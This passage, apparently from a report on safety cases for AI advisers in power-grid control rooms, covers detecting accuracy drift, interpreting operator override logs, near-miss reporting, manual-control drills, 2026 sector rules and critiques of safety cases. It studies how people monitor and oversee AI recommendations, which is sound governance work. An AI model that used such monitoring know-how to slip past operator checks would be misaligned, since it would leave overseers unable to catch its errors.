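Approval is based on tests of the grid as it was at the time, and new solar parks or power lines can make the AI less accurate. To detect this, the utility can keep recalculating the AI's recommendations with corrected data. It expects one unsafe recommendation a month, so it might investigate any month with four or more. If nothing has changed, this rule would cause a false alarm about once every four years. If the unsafe rate triples, the rule has a 35 percent chance of detecting the change in any given month, so detection would take about three months on average. A lower threshold would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

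Override logs are easier to collect, but they are also easier to misread because a low override rate doesn't show how many errors people caught, as with the Spanish police ratings. If operators reject 10 of 1,000 recommendations, they may have caught the AI's only 10 errors, or they may have rejected 10 good recommendations and accepted every bad one.

To tell these cases apart, someone has to check a sample of the accepted recommendations as well as the rejected ones. The log should record the advice, the data on the operator's screen, the time taken, the decision and what later turned out to be right. Even with a complete log, evidence accumulates slowly. If operators catch 10 of the year's 12 unsafe recommendations, the 95 percent confidence interval for their catch rate runs from 52 to 98 percent, so the utility still needs simulator tests.

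An unsafe recommendation that an operator catches is also a near miss that the utility should report, because another shift or another company using the same AI might not catch it. Aviation has a good model in the confidential reporting system that NASA has run for US pilots and controllers since 1976. AI has nothing as established. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people and lists information sharing, evidence collection and clearer responsibilities as work still to do. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies now use for AI under a September executive order.)

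Finally, the utility should regularly have each shift relieve overloads in the simulator with the AI switched off. It can time the shifts before the AI is introduced and compare later results with those times. If a shift can no longer relieve an overload before a line would overheat, the utility can't count manual control as a fallback in its safety case. It should decide in advance how to respond, for example with extra practice or a limit on the AI's use.

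### What different sectors require in 2026

Medical regulators come closest to requiring tests of people and machines together. FDA guidance from 2016 recommends at least 15 people from each user group in the final usability test of a device that needs one. Such tests look for design problems and don't estimate error rates. If all 15 people caught one planted error each, their true miss rate could still be as high as 18 percent. A separate FDA policy, finalized in December 2024, lets manufacturers get specified updates to an AI device approved in advance if they commit to a way of testing them.

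In Britain, stricter rules on monitoring medical devices after sale took effect in June 2025. NHS standards in England have long required a clinical safety case from both the supplier of health software and the organisation that uses it. Requiring both is sensible because a supplier can't know how busy a particular ward will be.

UL 4600 is a detailed American standard for vehicle safety cases. It is voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires it, and it covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it doesn't address the driver who must supervise a Level 2 car. UN Regulation 171, from 2024, requires driver-assistance systems to monitor the driver, but the United States doesn't apply it.

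The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has done some of the most detailed work on how people and AI share a task. In its guidance, EASA distinguishes AI that assists a person, AI that works in a team with a person, and more advanced automation, and asks for more evidence as the machine's authority grows. In November 2025, the agency proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI. TenneT's researchers use EASA's categories and classify their tool as assistance.

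CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing technical standards that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. One draft covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The work has run well behind its original 2025 deadline. The OCC (2026), a US federal bank regulator, has a framework for examiners that includes controls for people in and on the loop, along with testing and performance monitoring.

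The document most relevant to the utility, a NIST profile (sector guide) for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, doesn't exist yet. NIST announced it in April 2026. It will help operators choose risk management practices and tell developers what they need. As of its 30 September 2026 update, NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017) still listed only the profile's concept note.

According to that note, the profile will cover rigorous testing, fail-safe operation and systems that alert human supervisors when conditions worsen. The note doesn't mention automation bias or any measure of how well those supervisors perform, but it is only two pages long, and the full profile may cover both. None of the other regimes appears to set a minimum catch rate for people who oversee AI either, so the utility would have to choose and defend its own.

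### Can a safety case become paperwork?

A British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had treated the work as a documentation exercise. They had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open". The review concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire danger and prevented the loss. The aircraft involved no AI, but an AI project could easily fail in the same way, by copying "the operator will notice" from one document to the next.

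Leveson, the creator of STPA, is also a prominent critic of safety cases. In 2011 she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that supports them and overlook the rest. She said they should try to show that it is unsafe. This is a serious objection because the company that writes the case usually wants to use the system. Controlled evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is also scarce, since regulators tend to introduce safety cases along with other reforms.

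Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, focus them on the main risks, and have the people who run the equipment help write them. Some engineers now also record the strongest reasons to doubt each claim, and treat the claim as unproven until someone has answered them. For line A, one such reason would be that the operator's screens use the same data as the AI. An outside reviewer whose pay doesn't depend on the result could look for others.

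The utility can also make the document harder to ignore by stating what would prove it wrong. If the document claims that operators catch five in six unsafe recommendations, the utility should repeat the simulator test every year and after every major update. If operators no longer pass, the utility should remove the AI from the control room until they do, or until an independent check makes safety less dependent on operators catching its errors.
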